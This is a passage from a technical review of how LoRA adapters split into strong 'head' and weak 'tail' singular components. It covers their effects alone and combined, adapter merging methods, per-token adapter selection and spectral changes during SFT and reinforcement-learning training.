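Ignoring signs, the interaction averages about 0.21 in Run-Direct and 0.13 in Run-Deliberate, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for the full adapter's effect. The head's effect changes sign depending on whether the tail is present in nine of the 12 comparisons, although two of these reversals involve differences of about 0.01. On the standard in-distribution test in Run-Direct, adding the head to the base model lowers the score by 0.154, but adding it to a model that already has the tail raises the score by 0.069. Adding the tail barely changes the base model's score, but it raises the score of a model that already has the head by 0.219.

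So the head has the larger effect when loaded alone, but the trained behaviour depends on both parts. As in the ReLU example, a part that has no effect alone can still be necessary.

This problem also arises in activation patching, an interpretability method that copies internal values from one run of a language model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains it with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B (an AND gate), breaking A in a working model has an effect, but restoring A in a broken model does not, because B is still broken. If either A or B is enough (an OR gate), restoring A has an effect and breaking A does not. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third case, the ADDER gate, in which contributions sum, and proves that both kinds of intervention can detect it.

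Loading a part on the base model corresponds to restoring it, and deleting the part from the full adapter corresponds to breaking it. On the in-distribution tests, restoring the tail has almost no effect and breaking it has a large one, which is the AND pattern. In a pure AND gate, however, the head by itself would score the same as the base model, 0.161, but it scores 0.007. The tail may therefore also correct some harm that the head does. The four scores are not enough to determine how much of the tail's contribution is correction and how much is skill that only works in combination with the head.

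*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the same point mathematically for a simplified one-block model. It proves that the effects of patching a component in and of deleting it depend on two generally unrelated quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions. A plug-in score is therefore poor evidence of what deleting the same part would do.

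### Other ways of splitting an adapter

Other splits have produced different patterns. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) splits what an adapter adds at each matrix into a constant, equal to the update applied to the average input, and a remainder that varies with the input. Across 18 models with adapters for four behavioural traits, the constant alone kept 88% of the trained gain (interval 83% to 92%) and the remainder alone kept 33% (interval 23% to 43%). These add up to more than 100%, so the two parts partly duplicate each other. By contrast, on the standard in-distribution test in Run-Direct, the tail alone keeps −6% of the trained gain and the head alone keeps −237%.

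Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, split adapters by output direction. They took the directions that an adapter had learned partway through training, then divided the finished adapter into the part that writes along those directions and the part that does not. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results for two three-billion-parameter models were:

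| Version | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.324 | 0.484 |
| Full adapter | 0.613 | 0.619 |
| Learned directions only | 0.531 | 0.609 |
| Remainder only | 0.293 | 0.471 |

The learned directions alone recover about 72% of the gain on Qwen and 93% on Llama. In these adapters, unlike those of Zhang and colleagues, one part comes close to the trained behaviour without the other. On Qwen, the remainder contains only 4.1% of the squared size of the adapter's output matrices and slightly lowers the base model's score when loaded alone, but deleting it from the full adapter lowers the score by eight percentage points.

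Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReGRA*, trained a second adapter of rank 8 on top of a first one, then loaded the second adapter's singular components one at a time with the first adapter in place. The third component alone raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 2.91 points, more than the 1.27 points from all eight components together. On a programming test, the best single component gained 1.85 points, less than the 2.65 points from all eight. They ran each condition once, and the programming test has 378 problems, so each problem is worth 0.26 points.

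### Is the tail weak because of its directions or its strength?

The tail's components are weaker by definition, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of the squared norm the heads contain in the two runs. Among the 85 adapters in *LoRAForge* (2026), the median matrix reached 90% of its squared norm with 28.1% of its components for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 21.9% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Zhang and colleagues put 25% of the components in the head. If their adapters are similar, the head contains about 90% of the squared norm and the tail has about a third of the head's norm, which may partly explain the tail's weak effect. Scaling the tail to match the head's norm would test this, and is the most obvious missing control.

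Norm matching can itself distort the comparison. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that the rescaling factor depends on how concentrated each matrix's spectrum is. If the tail has 10% of the squared norm in one matrix and 40% in another, matching multiplies the first tail by 3.16 and the second by 1.58. This changes the balance between matrices as well as the overall strength. The paper therefore calls for separate controls for rank, direction, overall strength and matrix-by-matrix rescaling. Multiplying all the tails by a common factor would be one such control here.

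Equal norms also need not mean equal effects on real inputs. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, a successor to their *Spectral Surgery*, measure an update's average squared output as

c²(σ₁²q₁ + σ₂²q₂ + …),

where c is the LoRA scaling factor, the σᵢ are the singular values before scaling, and qᵢ is the average squared amount of the input that lies along the i-th input direction. In the running 2 × 2 example, the scaled squared strengths are 45 and 5. The two components would produce equally large outputs if the inputs' average squared amount along the tail's direction were nine times that along the head's. Matching the tail to the head by this measure would be fairer than matching their norms, but it requires running the model on sample data.

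The same paper offers indirect evidence that weaker components can be useful at higher strength. Tian and colleagues took 18 trained adapters of rank 16 and made their singular values more equal without changing their sum in each matrix. Average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 72.1% on the tasks the adapters were trained for, and from 69.6% to 72.8% on other tasks. But evening out the values at a constant sum also reduces the Frobenius norm. Controls with the same average squared output recovered much of the benefit, so the improvement does not come from the weaker components alone.

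### Would any 16 components do the same?

The head and tail differ in the number, strength and directions of their components. To test whether the leading directions are special, one could load several random sets of 16 components from the same adapter and compare their scores with the head's at matched strength.

As a related control, Sato and colleagues drew random output directions and kept only the part of the adapter that wrote along them. On Qwen, this part scored 0.313, about the same as the base model, while the rest of the adapter scored 0.617, about the same as the full adapter. The learned directions therefore did far better than random ones. But the learned directions contained 95.9% of the adapter's squared size and the random ones 0.6%. This control does not separate direction from strength either. Drawing components from within the adapter would reduce the imbalance, and rescaling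 them would remove the rest.

A second random control, which would keep the head's singular values but replace its directions with random ones, would show whether the head's low scores depend on anything the model learned. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that a random update of the same size as a fine-tuning update could cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60% to 5%. The Run-Direct head, which lowers every score, might be doing similar damage. Random damage is less likely to explain the effect of the Run-Deliberate head, which raises four of the six scores above the base model's. This is the best evidence in the table that a head alone carries something learned.

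The head's effect may not reflect the preference expressed in the training data. Altaf also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on real preferences, and again after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half of the pairs. The two updates had nearly the same spectrum and the same directions, even though the swapped data taught no consistent preference. This was full-parameter training of one small model with modest preference strength, so LoRA adapters may differ. Loading the head of an adapter trained on swapped preferences would be an easy way to check which effects depend on the content of the preferences.

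### The choice of k

Zhang and colleagues report the plug-in scores only for k = 16, where the standard in-distribution score in Run-Direct is 0.007. The score is 0.161 with no components loaded and 0.226 with all 64, so accuracy must fall and then recover as components are added. Testing several values of k would show whether restoring the behaviour takes only a few components just beyond the sixteenth or most of the remaining 48. If a few were enough, the split would be in the wrong place.

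Other adapters have quite different curves. Li and colleagues kept only the k strongest components of a rank-16 adapter and found that accuracy was highest at k = 3, so the head alone beat the full adapter. Removing only the leading component lowered scores by 3.97 points on two programming tests and 8.03 points on mathematics, while removing most of the others made little difference. Their adapters came from supervised training on tasks close to the tests and changed only the query, key and value matrices. Leading components alone have also been enough in some reinforcement-learning experiments.

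*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) added up seven rank-16 adapters, each trained for a different model, and truncated the sum. Keeping 16 components lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, keeping four lowered it by 7.4, and keeping one lowered it by 22.4.

### How much could be chance?

Zhang and colleagues trained one adapter for each task mix and don't report error bars or the number of test questions. Even with 100 questions per test, chance would very rarely produce the largest gaps in the table, such as 0.226 against 0.007. Smaller differences are less certain. With 400 questions, a score of 0.161 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.036, and the fall from 0.086 to 0.063 out of distribution in Run-Direct could easily be chance.

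Results also vary between training runs, and adding more questions would not reduce that variation. Another experiment in the same paper also reports scores for both task mixes trained in full, averaged over the two wordings. There, Run-Direct scores 0.115 out of distribution and the base model 0.068. The corresponding averages in the plug-in test are 0.053 and 0.062, so training appears to help in one experiment and hurt slightly in the other. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Tian and colleagues trained three adapters for each combination of model and task and computed intervals by resampling the adapters. Doing the same for the plug-in test would show whether this kind of training typically produces a head that wipes out in-distribution accuracy, or whether that happened by chance in a sample of two runs.

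## What happens when parts of different adapters are combined?

After testing each part alone, Zhang and colleagues joined the Run-Direct head to the Run-Deliberate tail, and the Run-Deliberate head to the Run-Direct tail. They used rank concatenation, so each mixed adapter is the exact sum of its two parts. If the head determines how a model approaches problems, each mixture should behave like the run that supplied its head.

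The table compares each mixture with six versions from the plug-in test. Each number is the mean absolute difference (MAD) over the six test scores, so smaller numbers mean more similar scores.

| Compared with | Run-Direct head, Run-Deliberate tail | Run-Deliberate head, Run-Direct tail |
|---|---|---|
| Run-Direct, head alone | 0.034 | 0.148 |
| Run-Deliberate, head alone | 0.145 | 0.032 |
| Run-Direct, full adapter | 0.183 | 0.133 |
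| Run-Deliberate, full adapter | 0.187 | 0.108 |
| Run-Direct, tail alone | 0.104 | 0.126 |
| Run-Deliberate, tail alone | 0.112 | 0.119 |

Each mixture is by far closest to its own head when that head is loaded alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head is the main carrier of a run's problem-solving bias.

This conclusion depends on using the head alone to represent the run, although the plug-in test showed that a head alone can behave quite differently from the full adapter. When the mixtures are compared with the full adapters, the link between a mixture's behaviour and its head is much less clear. The mixture with the Run-Direct head is almost equally far from the full Run-Direct adapter (0.183) and the full Run-Deliberate adapter (0.187). The mixture with the Run-Deliberate head is closer to the full Run-Deliberate adapter, but only by 0.025.

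The two full adapters also have very similar scores. Their MAD, calculated from the accuracy table, is 0.032, compared with 0.162 for the two heads alone. The trained runs therefore differ little on these tests, which leaves little difference for the heads to carry. Most of the difference between the heads disappears when each is combined with its own tail.

### A tail has its largest effect with its own head

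The same figures show how far each tail moves the scores when added to the base model or to either head:

| Starting point | Adding the Run-Direct tail | Adding the Run-Deliberate tail |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Run-Direct head | 0.205 | 0.034 |
| Run-Deliberate head | 0.032 | 0.125 |

Each tail has a large effect on the head it trained with and a small effect on the other run's head. The effect therefore depends on the pairing, and a tail seems to be fitted to its own head. A difference in strength between the tails would not explain this result alone, because the stronger tail would have the larger effect on both heads. A difference in sensitivity between the heads would not explain it alone either, because the more sensitive head would respond more to both tails.

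Zhang and colleagues do not publish the mixtures' accuracies, but the MAD figures limit them, because the average scores of two versions cannot differ by more than their MAD. The mixture with the Run-Direct head must average between about 0.077 and 0.090 over the six tests. The base model averages 0.166 and the full adapters average 0.260 and 0.250, so exchanging tails between two adapters that both improve accuracy produced one that roughly halves it. The other mixture averages between about 0.185 and 0.204, better than the base model but worse than either full adapter.

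Each task mix was trained only once, so it is unclear whether the parts fail to fit because the tasks differed or because any two training runs differ. Exchanging parts between two runs with the same tasks but different random seeds would separate these explanations. Adding a random tail of the same strength would show whether the other run's tail is any better than noise.

### Why adding adapters causes interference

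People usually combine adapters for a different purpose: they want one model with the skills of several complete adapters. The simplest method is to add the updates. For an input x from the first task, a weight matrix then outputs

W₀x + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x.

The last term was absent when the first adapter was trained. Each singular component of ΔW₂, with strength σ, output direction u and input direction v, adds σ(vᵀx)u to the output. For example, if x = (1, 0), σ = 2 and v = (0.6, 0.8), the component adds 1.2u. A component adds nothing only when x is at right angles to v.

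Researchers often try to predict this interference by writing each adapter's whole update as one long list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity between the lists. A cosine near zero supposedly means that the adapters will not disturb each other. For one matrix, however, the cosine is proportional to a sum over all pairs of components,

Σ σᵢτⱼ(uᵢ·pⱼ)(vᵢ·qⱼ),

where σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ belong to one update and τⱼ, pⱼ and qⱼ are the strengths, output directions and input directions of the other. Two updates with the same input directions and perpendicular output directions have a cosine of zero, yet each responds fully to the other task's inputs. Positive and negative terms can also cancel.

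Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots*, give an example with two tiny networks that compute b·ReLU(ax) from a number x. Both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Training changes (a, b) by (1, 1) in the first network, which then gives a positive output for positive inputs, and by (−1, 1) in the second, which gives a positive output for negative inputs. These changes have a cosine of zero, but adding them gives a = 0, so the combined network outputs zero for every input.

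Evidence from larger models also suggests that the cosine is a weak guide. According to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), *No Task Left Behind* (2025) found only a weak correlation between cosine and the gain from merging. The 2025 paper also found that the strongest singular directions, where most of the harmful interference occurs, can overlap heavily even when the overall cosine is small.

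In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate adapters on different text passages and found average cosines of 0.001 to 0.025 between them. A cosine near zero may therefore be the normal result of separate training rather than a sign that two adapters will combine well.

### Making the singular directions of different tasks orthogonal

SVD makes the components of one update orthogonal to each other, but *AdaRank* (2025) points out that decomposing each task separately leaves correlations between the components of different tasks. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, remove these correlations before merging. For T tasks, their method processes each weight matrix as follows:

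1. Decompose each task's update and keep the strongest 1/T of its components.
2. Place the output directions from all tasks side by side in a matrix U and the input directions in a matrix V, with the strengths in a diagonal matrix Σ.
3. Replace U and V with the closest matrices whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
4. Multiply the matrices back together as UΣVᵀ, scale the result and add it to the base weights.

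Suppose two tasks have one component each, with input directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Step 3 rotates both by about 18 degrees in opposite directions, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). Before the rotation, the input (1, 0) activates the first task's component at full strength and the second's at 0.6 of full strength. Afterwards, it activates them at 0.95 and 0.32. The interference falls by almost half, but some remains because the method rotates the directions in the adapters without changing the model's inputs.

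Gargiulo and colleagues measure interference by adding up the absolute entries of

(UᵀU − I)Σ(VᵀV − I),

where I is the identity matrix. For two components whose output directions have cosine a and whose input directions have cosine b, this comes to |ab|(σ₁ + σ₂). The supplement to *Task Singular Vectors* describes the same dependence on angle: collinear directions interfere most, perpendicular ones leave the tasks independent, and others fall in between. Like the cosine of whole updates, this measure is zero when only the output directions are perpendicular, even if one task's inputs strongly activate the other task's component.

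The first step, truncation, matters because a 768 × 768 matrix has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular input directions. Eight updates from full fine-tuning can have 8 × 768 = 6,144 directions between them, so keeping an eighth of each update leaves exactly 768. *Model Merging* (2026), which presents the same method, reports that truncation and orthogonalisation together achieve more than the sum of their separate gains. Eight LoRA adapters of rank 16 have only 128 directions per matrix, so they could be made orthogonal without truncation.

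In image classifiers, Gargiulo and colleagues compressed the updates to 10% of their size while keeping 99% of the accuracy, and their merging method beat earlier ones by about 15 percentage points. *Model Merging* reports lower interference and higher accuracy in merges of 8, 14 and 20 tasks. These image models were fully fine-tuned, so the results don't show how well the method works on LoRA adapters for language models.

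Truncation also assumes that the head preserves a task's behaviour without the tail. This was approximately true of the image classifiers but not of the Run-Direct head, so testing each truncated adapter by itself before merging would be sensible. Strong components may also interfere the most. *AdaRank* added the components of one task individually to a model merged from the others and found that dominant components can seriously harm the other tasks. Its method learns which components to keep, so it can drop a strong component and keep a weaker one.

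### Aligning adapters before merging

Stoica and colleagues used SVD differently in KnOTS, a method they designed for LoRA because existing merging methods work worse on LoRA adapters than on fully fine-tuned models. When they passed the same inputs through updates for different tasks, the outputs of LoRA updates were much less similar in structure than those of full updates. They suspect that each low-rank update is limited to a small set of directions that suit its own dataset, and that these directions differ between adapters.

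KnOTS places the updates for one matrix side by side and decomposes them together:

[ΔW₁ ΔW₂ … ΔWₙ] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ V₂ᵀ … Vₙᵀ].

All the updates now share the same output directions U and strengths Σ, but each has its own matrix Vᵢᵀ, which determines how it responds to inputs. KnOTS merges the Vᵢᵀ matrices into one and multiplies UΣ by the result to get a single update.

The decomposition alone does not reduce interference. If one merges the Vᵢᵀ by adding them, then

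UΣ(V₁ᵀ + V₂ᵀ) = ΔW₁ + ΔW₂,

which is plain addition again. KnOTS helps only when the merging step treats individual entries differently, as in *TIES-Merging* (2023). TIES discards the smallest entries of each update, chooses the dominant sign for each position, and merges only the entries with that sign. After the change of coordinates, an entry describes how an update responds to part of the input along a shared output direction, so discarding small or conflicting entries seems to do less damage.

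The table gives the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialised models' accuracy, averaged over tasks. All the models used LoRA.

| Models merged | Plain addition | TIES | KnOTS with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small image classifiers (ViT-B/32) | 63.7 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
| Eight larger image classifiers (ViT-L/14) | 74.4 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| Six Llama 3 8B models | 90.2 | 90.0 | 92.9 |

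KnOTS also improved on TIES at every rank from 4 to 768 on the smaller classifier, with a gain of 6 points at rank 4. The gain depends heavily on the merging rule, though. With DARE-TIES, which discards entries at random, KnOTS added only 0.2 points on both the small classifiers and Llama.

Even the best merged classifier loses a lot of accuracy. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the specialised model is 99.0% accurate and the KnOTS merge reaches only 49.3% of that. The Llama results look much better partly because the six tasks are so similar. All of them involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the results are little evidence of how well, for example, a mathematics adapter would combine with a programming adapter.

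Later papers identify two limitations. *PGSB* (2026) notes that KnOTS gives the updates a common set of output directions but no common set of input directions, and that decomposing the full matrices becomes expensive in large models. The expense is avoidable, because

[B₁A₁ B₂A₂] = [B₁ B₂] [A₁ 0; 0 A₂],

so the QR shortcut for a single adapter also works here. *Compress then Merge* (2026) points out that the alignment keeps all the information in the adapters. Fitting the merged update into one adapter of the original rank therefore still requires truncation.

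### How well do merged LoRA language models work?

Chen and Tan (2026) ran a harder test in *HiP-LoRA*, training separate adapters for general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and science questions on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding ordinary rank-16 adapters together changed the scores by 20.24 points on average, and some abilities, such as answering science questions, collapsed. TIES reduced the average drop to 13.8 points, but 38% of the merges they sampled still fell below 90% of the corresponding specialised score.

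Chen and Tan changed how adapters are trained rather than how they are merged. They decomposed the frozen weight matrix W₀ and identified its 32 strongest singular components. Their adapters can adjust the strengths of these components, but training penalises the adjustments, especially those to the strongest components. A separate low-rank update makes all other changes and must be orthogonal to the input and output directions of the 32 components.

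Merging these adapters by plain addition lowered scores by 5.42 points on average, about a quarter of the drop with ordinary LoRA. With TIES, the drop was 4.7 points, and 4.5% of merges fell below the 90% threshold. This training does not make the adapters orthogonal to one another, so the improvement suggests that much of the damage comes from several updates disturbing the same important directions of the base model. Comparing adapters only with each other would miss this problem.

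The experiment repeated the training with three random seeds, so it is fairly strong evidence about these tasks. But the ordinary general-knowledge adapter scored only 37.3% on MMLU, a four-choice test where guessing gives 25%. Better adapters might lose more or less when merged.

Yang and colleagues show that merging works less well as the number of adapters grows. Their adapters come from a hypernetwork, a model that reads a document and directly outputs an adapter containing the document's information. They merged the adapters for several documents and asked questions about each document. The table shows how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, out of 100, for the hypernetwork Doc-to-LoRA with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model.

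| Method | 2 documents | 5 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right document's adapter alone | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Exact sum | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 |
| Exact average | 24.1 | 19.3 | 18.6 |
| Average, truncated by SVD to rank 8 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| TIES | 43.7 | 21.9 | 16.4 |
| *Latent Merger* | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |

*Latent Merger* uses a small trained network to combine the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents before they become adapters. It does best in every column but still loses more than half of the score at five documents.

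For two documents, truncating the average to rank 8 doubles its score, from 24.1 to 48.5. This suggests that the tail of a merged update can be harmful, whereas Zhang and colleagues' full adapters needed their tails. But the effect may be specific to this hypernetwork, since truncation made almost no difference with SHINE, the other one Yang and colleagues tested (44.3 against 44.6). They don't explain why the two differ.

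SHINE adapters are also more similar to each other than ordinary adapters are. The average cosine between two of them is 0.888, so adding ten makes their shared part almost ten times as strong. This probably explains why the sum of five or ten SHINE adapters scored zero. Ordinary adapters with cosines near zero should not have this problem.

### Selecting adapters for each token

A model can avoid much of this interference by leaving the adapters separate and choosing between them as it runs. Fleshman and Van Durme do this in LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG), which stores each adapter as U and ΣVᵀ. For each token, at each adapted layer, LAG selects an adapter in two stages:

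1. It computes |a·x| for every adapter in the library, where a is the top row of ΣVᵀ and x is the token's current vector, and keeps the 20 adapters with the largest values.
2. It computes the length of ΣVᵀx for each of these and uses the adapter with the greatest length.

Multiplying by U does not change a vector's length, so the length in the second stage equals that of the adapter's full output, ΔWx. LAG therefore chooses the shortlisted adapter that would change the token's vector most. Suppose two rank-2 adapters produce (3, 0) and (2, 3) for a token. The first has the larger top entry, but its length is 3 and the second's is about 3.6, so LAG uses the second. An older method, Arrow, compares only the top rows and would use the first.

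Fleshman and Van Durme trained 1,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each on one Wikipedia article, and five more for tasks such as fact checking and question answering. They compared each method with an oracle that always uses the correct article and task adapters. The model without adapters averaged 59.5% of the oracle's performance, Arrow 84.8% and LAG 92.1%. Most of LAG's advantage over Arrow came from linking names to the right Wikipedia entry, where LAG scored 89.2% and Arrow 62.6%. On question answering, LAG did no better than the model without adapters, and both scored 86.0%.

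The shortlist avoids most of the computation needed to examine every adapter in full. For n adapters of rank r and a shortlist of k, the number of operations is proportional to n + rk, compared with nr without the shortlist. In this experiment, those values are 1,160 and 8,000. A shortlist of about five adapters performed nearly as well as one of 20.

When the articles are available, LAG has no clear advantage over retrieving their text and putting it in the prompt. Retrieved text combined with LAG's choice of task adapter reached 95.0% of the oracle's performance. Fleshman and Van Durme found no statistically significant difference between this and using LAG for both the knowledge and the task.

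Choosing the adapter with the largest output could also favour strong adapters over relevant ones, because doubling an adapter's strength doubles its score on every token. Training method can affect strength considerably. For the same passages and the same Gemma model, Yang and colleagues measured an average Frobenius norm of 5.6 for adapters trained to predict the text and 3.5 for adapters trained to answer questions about it. LAG reduces this problem by choosing task and article adapters separately, and Fleshman and Van Durme trained all their article adapters the same way. In a library collected from many developers, each adapter might need to be divided by its norm before the adapters are compared.

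LAG still combines adapters to some extent, since it adds the chosen task adapter to the chosen article adapter and may choose different ones at the next layer or for the next token. But it loads complete updates at each matrix, so every head keeps its own tail. *Model Merging* describes a finer-grained alternative that routes each input to the most relevant singular vectors from different tasks. This again requires those vectors to work without the rest of their updates.

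## How do the head and tail form during training, and can either be trained alone?

Zhang and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B on synthetic preferences and saved it at intervals to follow its spectrum through training. They call this run the reference trajectory. The table gives the median effective rank over all the adapted matrices, and the three largest singular values at the two steps where they were reported.

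| Training step | Median effective rank | Three largest singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 43.57 | 0.0014, 0.0012, 0.0007 |
| 93 | 41.48 | – |
| 217 | 42.60 | – |
| 837 | 42.03 | 0.0170, 0.0069, 0.0059 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the early fall as the formation of a head, and the partial rebound as a sign that the tail persists. The tail clearly persists, since an effective rank of 42 out of a possible 64 is far from a low-rank collapse. The evidence that the head forms during the early fall is weaker, because the fall is only about 5% and comes from a single run. The head also seems to predate the fall, since at step 31 the three largest singular values were already several times the rest, which were around 0.0001.

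The largest singular value grew twelvefold while the effective rank barely changed, so the tail must have grown too. As a rough estimate, if a typical matrix has the values in the table and its other 61 singular values are equal, those 61 values grew about ninefold, from about 0.00012 at step 31 to about 0.00104 at step 837. Most of the change was therefore growth of the whole update, with the head growing only slightly faster than the tail.

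Depending on the formula for effective rank, the same run can look almost flat or strongly concentrated. When effective rank is computed from the squares of the same estimated singular values, it falls from about 7.4 to 5.1, or by roughly 30%.

Some of the concentration may come from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) measured how single training steps changed the weights of GPT-2 Small with a rank-128 adapter. The common optimiser AdamW concentrated each step in a few directions, while Muon, which evens out the singular values of its steps, used many more. Zhang and colleagues do not name their optimiser, so it is hard to tell how much of the head comes from the preferences rather than the optimiser.

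### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the training method also affects the spectrum. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, they trained rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models of one to seven billion parameters. They used GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems, and four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005, which set the size of each training step. They computed effective rank from squared singular values, so their figures are not comparable with the reference run's effective rank of 42.

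With GRPO, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate. With SFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at rates between 0.00005 and 0.0005 it started to rise after about 25 steps.

Some of these rates ruin the model. In separate runs on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B trained with GRPO reached 42.4% accuracy at a rate of 0.00005, but only 0.15% at 0.0005 and zero at 0.005. The most useful comparison is therefore at 0.00005, where SFT reached 43.0%. The effective rank moved in opposite directions for the two methods at this rate despite their similar accuracy, so a more concentrated spectrum is evidently not a general sign of better or worse training.

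Liu and colleagues also measured how far the adapter's directions turned after step 5, using the average squared cosine between the old and new sets of directions. At small learning rates, the output directions turned much faster under GRPO than under SFT, and the gap narrowed at higher rates. This result is compatible with Cai and colleagues' finding that the strongest output direction follows an almost straight path during reinforcement learning, because the measure covers all 16 directions.

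Whether the input or output directions turn more during training depends on the initial values of A and B. The output directions turned more with the usual zeros in B and random numbers in A, while the input directions turned more when Liu and colleagues put the zeros in A instead.

### The effect of subtracting the average reward

To find the cause of these differences, Liu and colleagues changed SFT into GRPO one ingredient at a time. Suppose the model writes four answers to a prompt and only the first is correct:

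| Training method | Source of the answers | Weights of the four answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Given solutions | – |
| Rejection sampling | The model, before training | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rejection sampling with the average subtracted | The model, before training | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| GRPO | The model, during training | Also relative to the average |

Rejection sampling behaved like SFT, and subtracting the average made it behave like GRPO. Both versions of rejection sampling used the same stored answers, so this is good evidence that the subtraction causes the difference, rather than the source of the answers or fresh sampling. But the subtraction also makes the model learn from wrong answers, by giving them negative weights, and drops every prompt whose answers are all correct. The experiment does not separate these effects.

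Liu and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model that learns from pairs of related inputs. If its errors on a pair are 5 and 3, subtracting their average of 4 removes the shared part of the error and leaves only the contrast, 1 and −1.

Fitting the data then strengthens the directions that already respond strongly, which concentrates the spectrum, while noise in the gradients spreads strength more evenly. Doubling the learning rate doubles the concentrating effect and quadruples the spreading effect, so at a high enough rate the spectrum spreads out. Subtracting the average weakens the spreading effect more than the concentrating one. It also removes much of the shared signal that keeps successive steps pointing the same way, so the directions turn faster.

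Liu and colleagues prove this assuming small changes to the base model, many irrelevant input dimensions and plain stochastic gradient descent. Their experiments used Adam on real language models, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the results.

They did not test DPO, the method used to train the two adapters that Zhang and colleagues decomposed. However, DPO's gradient gives the preferred and rejected answers equal and opposite weights, as subtracting the average does for one correct and one incorrect answer. If the subtraction is what concentrates the spectrum, DPO should concentrate it too. The reference run fits this prediction only when effective rank is computed from squared singular values, and even then only by the rough estimate above.

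Liu and colleagues also changed the spectrum deliberately. For SFT, they trained B with plain gradient descent instead of Adam and evened out the singular values of each step. For GRPO, they kept Adam and evened out only the part of each step that lay outside the adapter's current output directions. These changes raised Llama-3.2-3B's GSM8K score from 43.0% to 45.7% with SFT and from 42.4% to 47.7% with GRPO. The new settings did best in all four SFT comparisons and six of eight GRPO comparisons, but Llama-3.2-3B's MATH score with GRPO fell from 9.4% to 8.2%.

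These gains may be slightly overstated because Liu and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by test accuracy. Evening out the steps while keeping Adam for B did not consistently help SFT, so the benefit there depends on combining the changes.

### Training with only the head or only the tail

A head that has a large effect in a finished adapter might still be unable to learn the task without the tail. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on the Run-Direct and Run-Deliberate task mixes again. After every optimiser step, they decomposed the whole update accumulated so far. In head-only training they kept only the 16 strongest components, and in tail-only training they deleted those 16. They then wrote the result back into B and A before the next step. The table gives accuracy averaged over the standard and reworded questions.

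| Test and task mix | Base model | Full training | Head-only | Tail-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, Run-Direct | 0.1388 | 0.2775 | 0.1625 | 0.1388 |
| In-distribution, Run-Deliberate | 0.1388 | 0.3250 | 0.1975 | 0.1388 |
| Out-of-distribution, Run-Direct | 0.0675 | 0.1150 | 0.0100 | 0.0675 |
| Out-of-distribution, Run-Deliberate | 0.0675 | 0.0663 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| TRAP, Run-Direct | 0.2938 | 0.5063 | 0.3050 | 0.2938 |
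| TRAP, Run-Deliberate | 0.2938 | 0.5650 | 0.3175 | 0.2938 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head contributes to learning but is not sufficient for it, and that the tail helps complete learning and preserve breadth.

Head-only training achieved 17% of the full in-distribution gain in Run-Direct and 32% in Run-Deliberate, and less than 10% of the gain on TRAP in both. Out of distribution, it did worse than no training. Some of the small gains could be due to chance. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/800 after rounding, which suggests 800 answers per score. The head-only gain would then be 19 answers in Run-Direct, which is well within sampling error, and 47 in Run-Deliberate, which would be hard to explain by chance.

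### Why tail-only training may be bound to fail

After tail-only training, the model's scores matched the base model's to four decimals on all three tests in both runs. If each test had 800 answers, that is exactly 111, 54 and 235 correct answers each time. The tails of the finished adapters, however, had small but visible effects in the plug-in test. The tail-only adapters most likely contained almost nothing.

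The procedure itself could empty them. A rank-64 adapter has 64 slots, each consisting of a column of B and the matching row of A. After the first step, tail-only training deletes 16 components, and the remaining 48 need only 48 slots. Zhang and colleagues pad the spare slots with zeros, which plain gradient descent never refills. The rank then shrinks as follows:

| Optimiser step | Largest possible rank before deletion | After deletion |
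|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 48 |
| 2 | 48 | 32 |
| 3 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |

After four steps, B and A contain only zeros and training cannot restart. Deleting 16 random nonzero components after every step would have the same result, so this outcome would not be evidence about the strongest components in particular.

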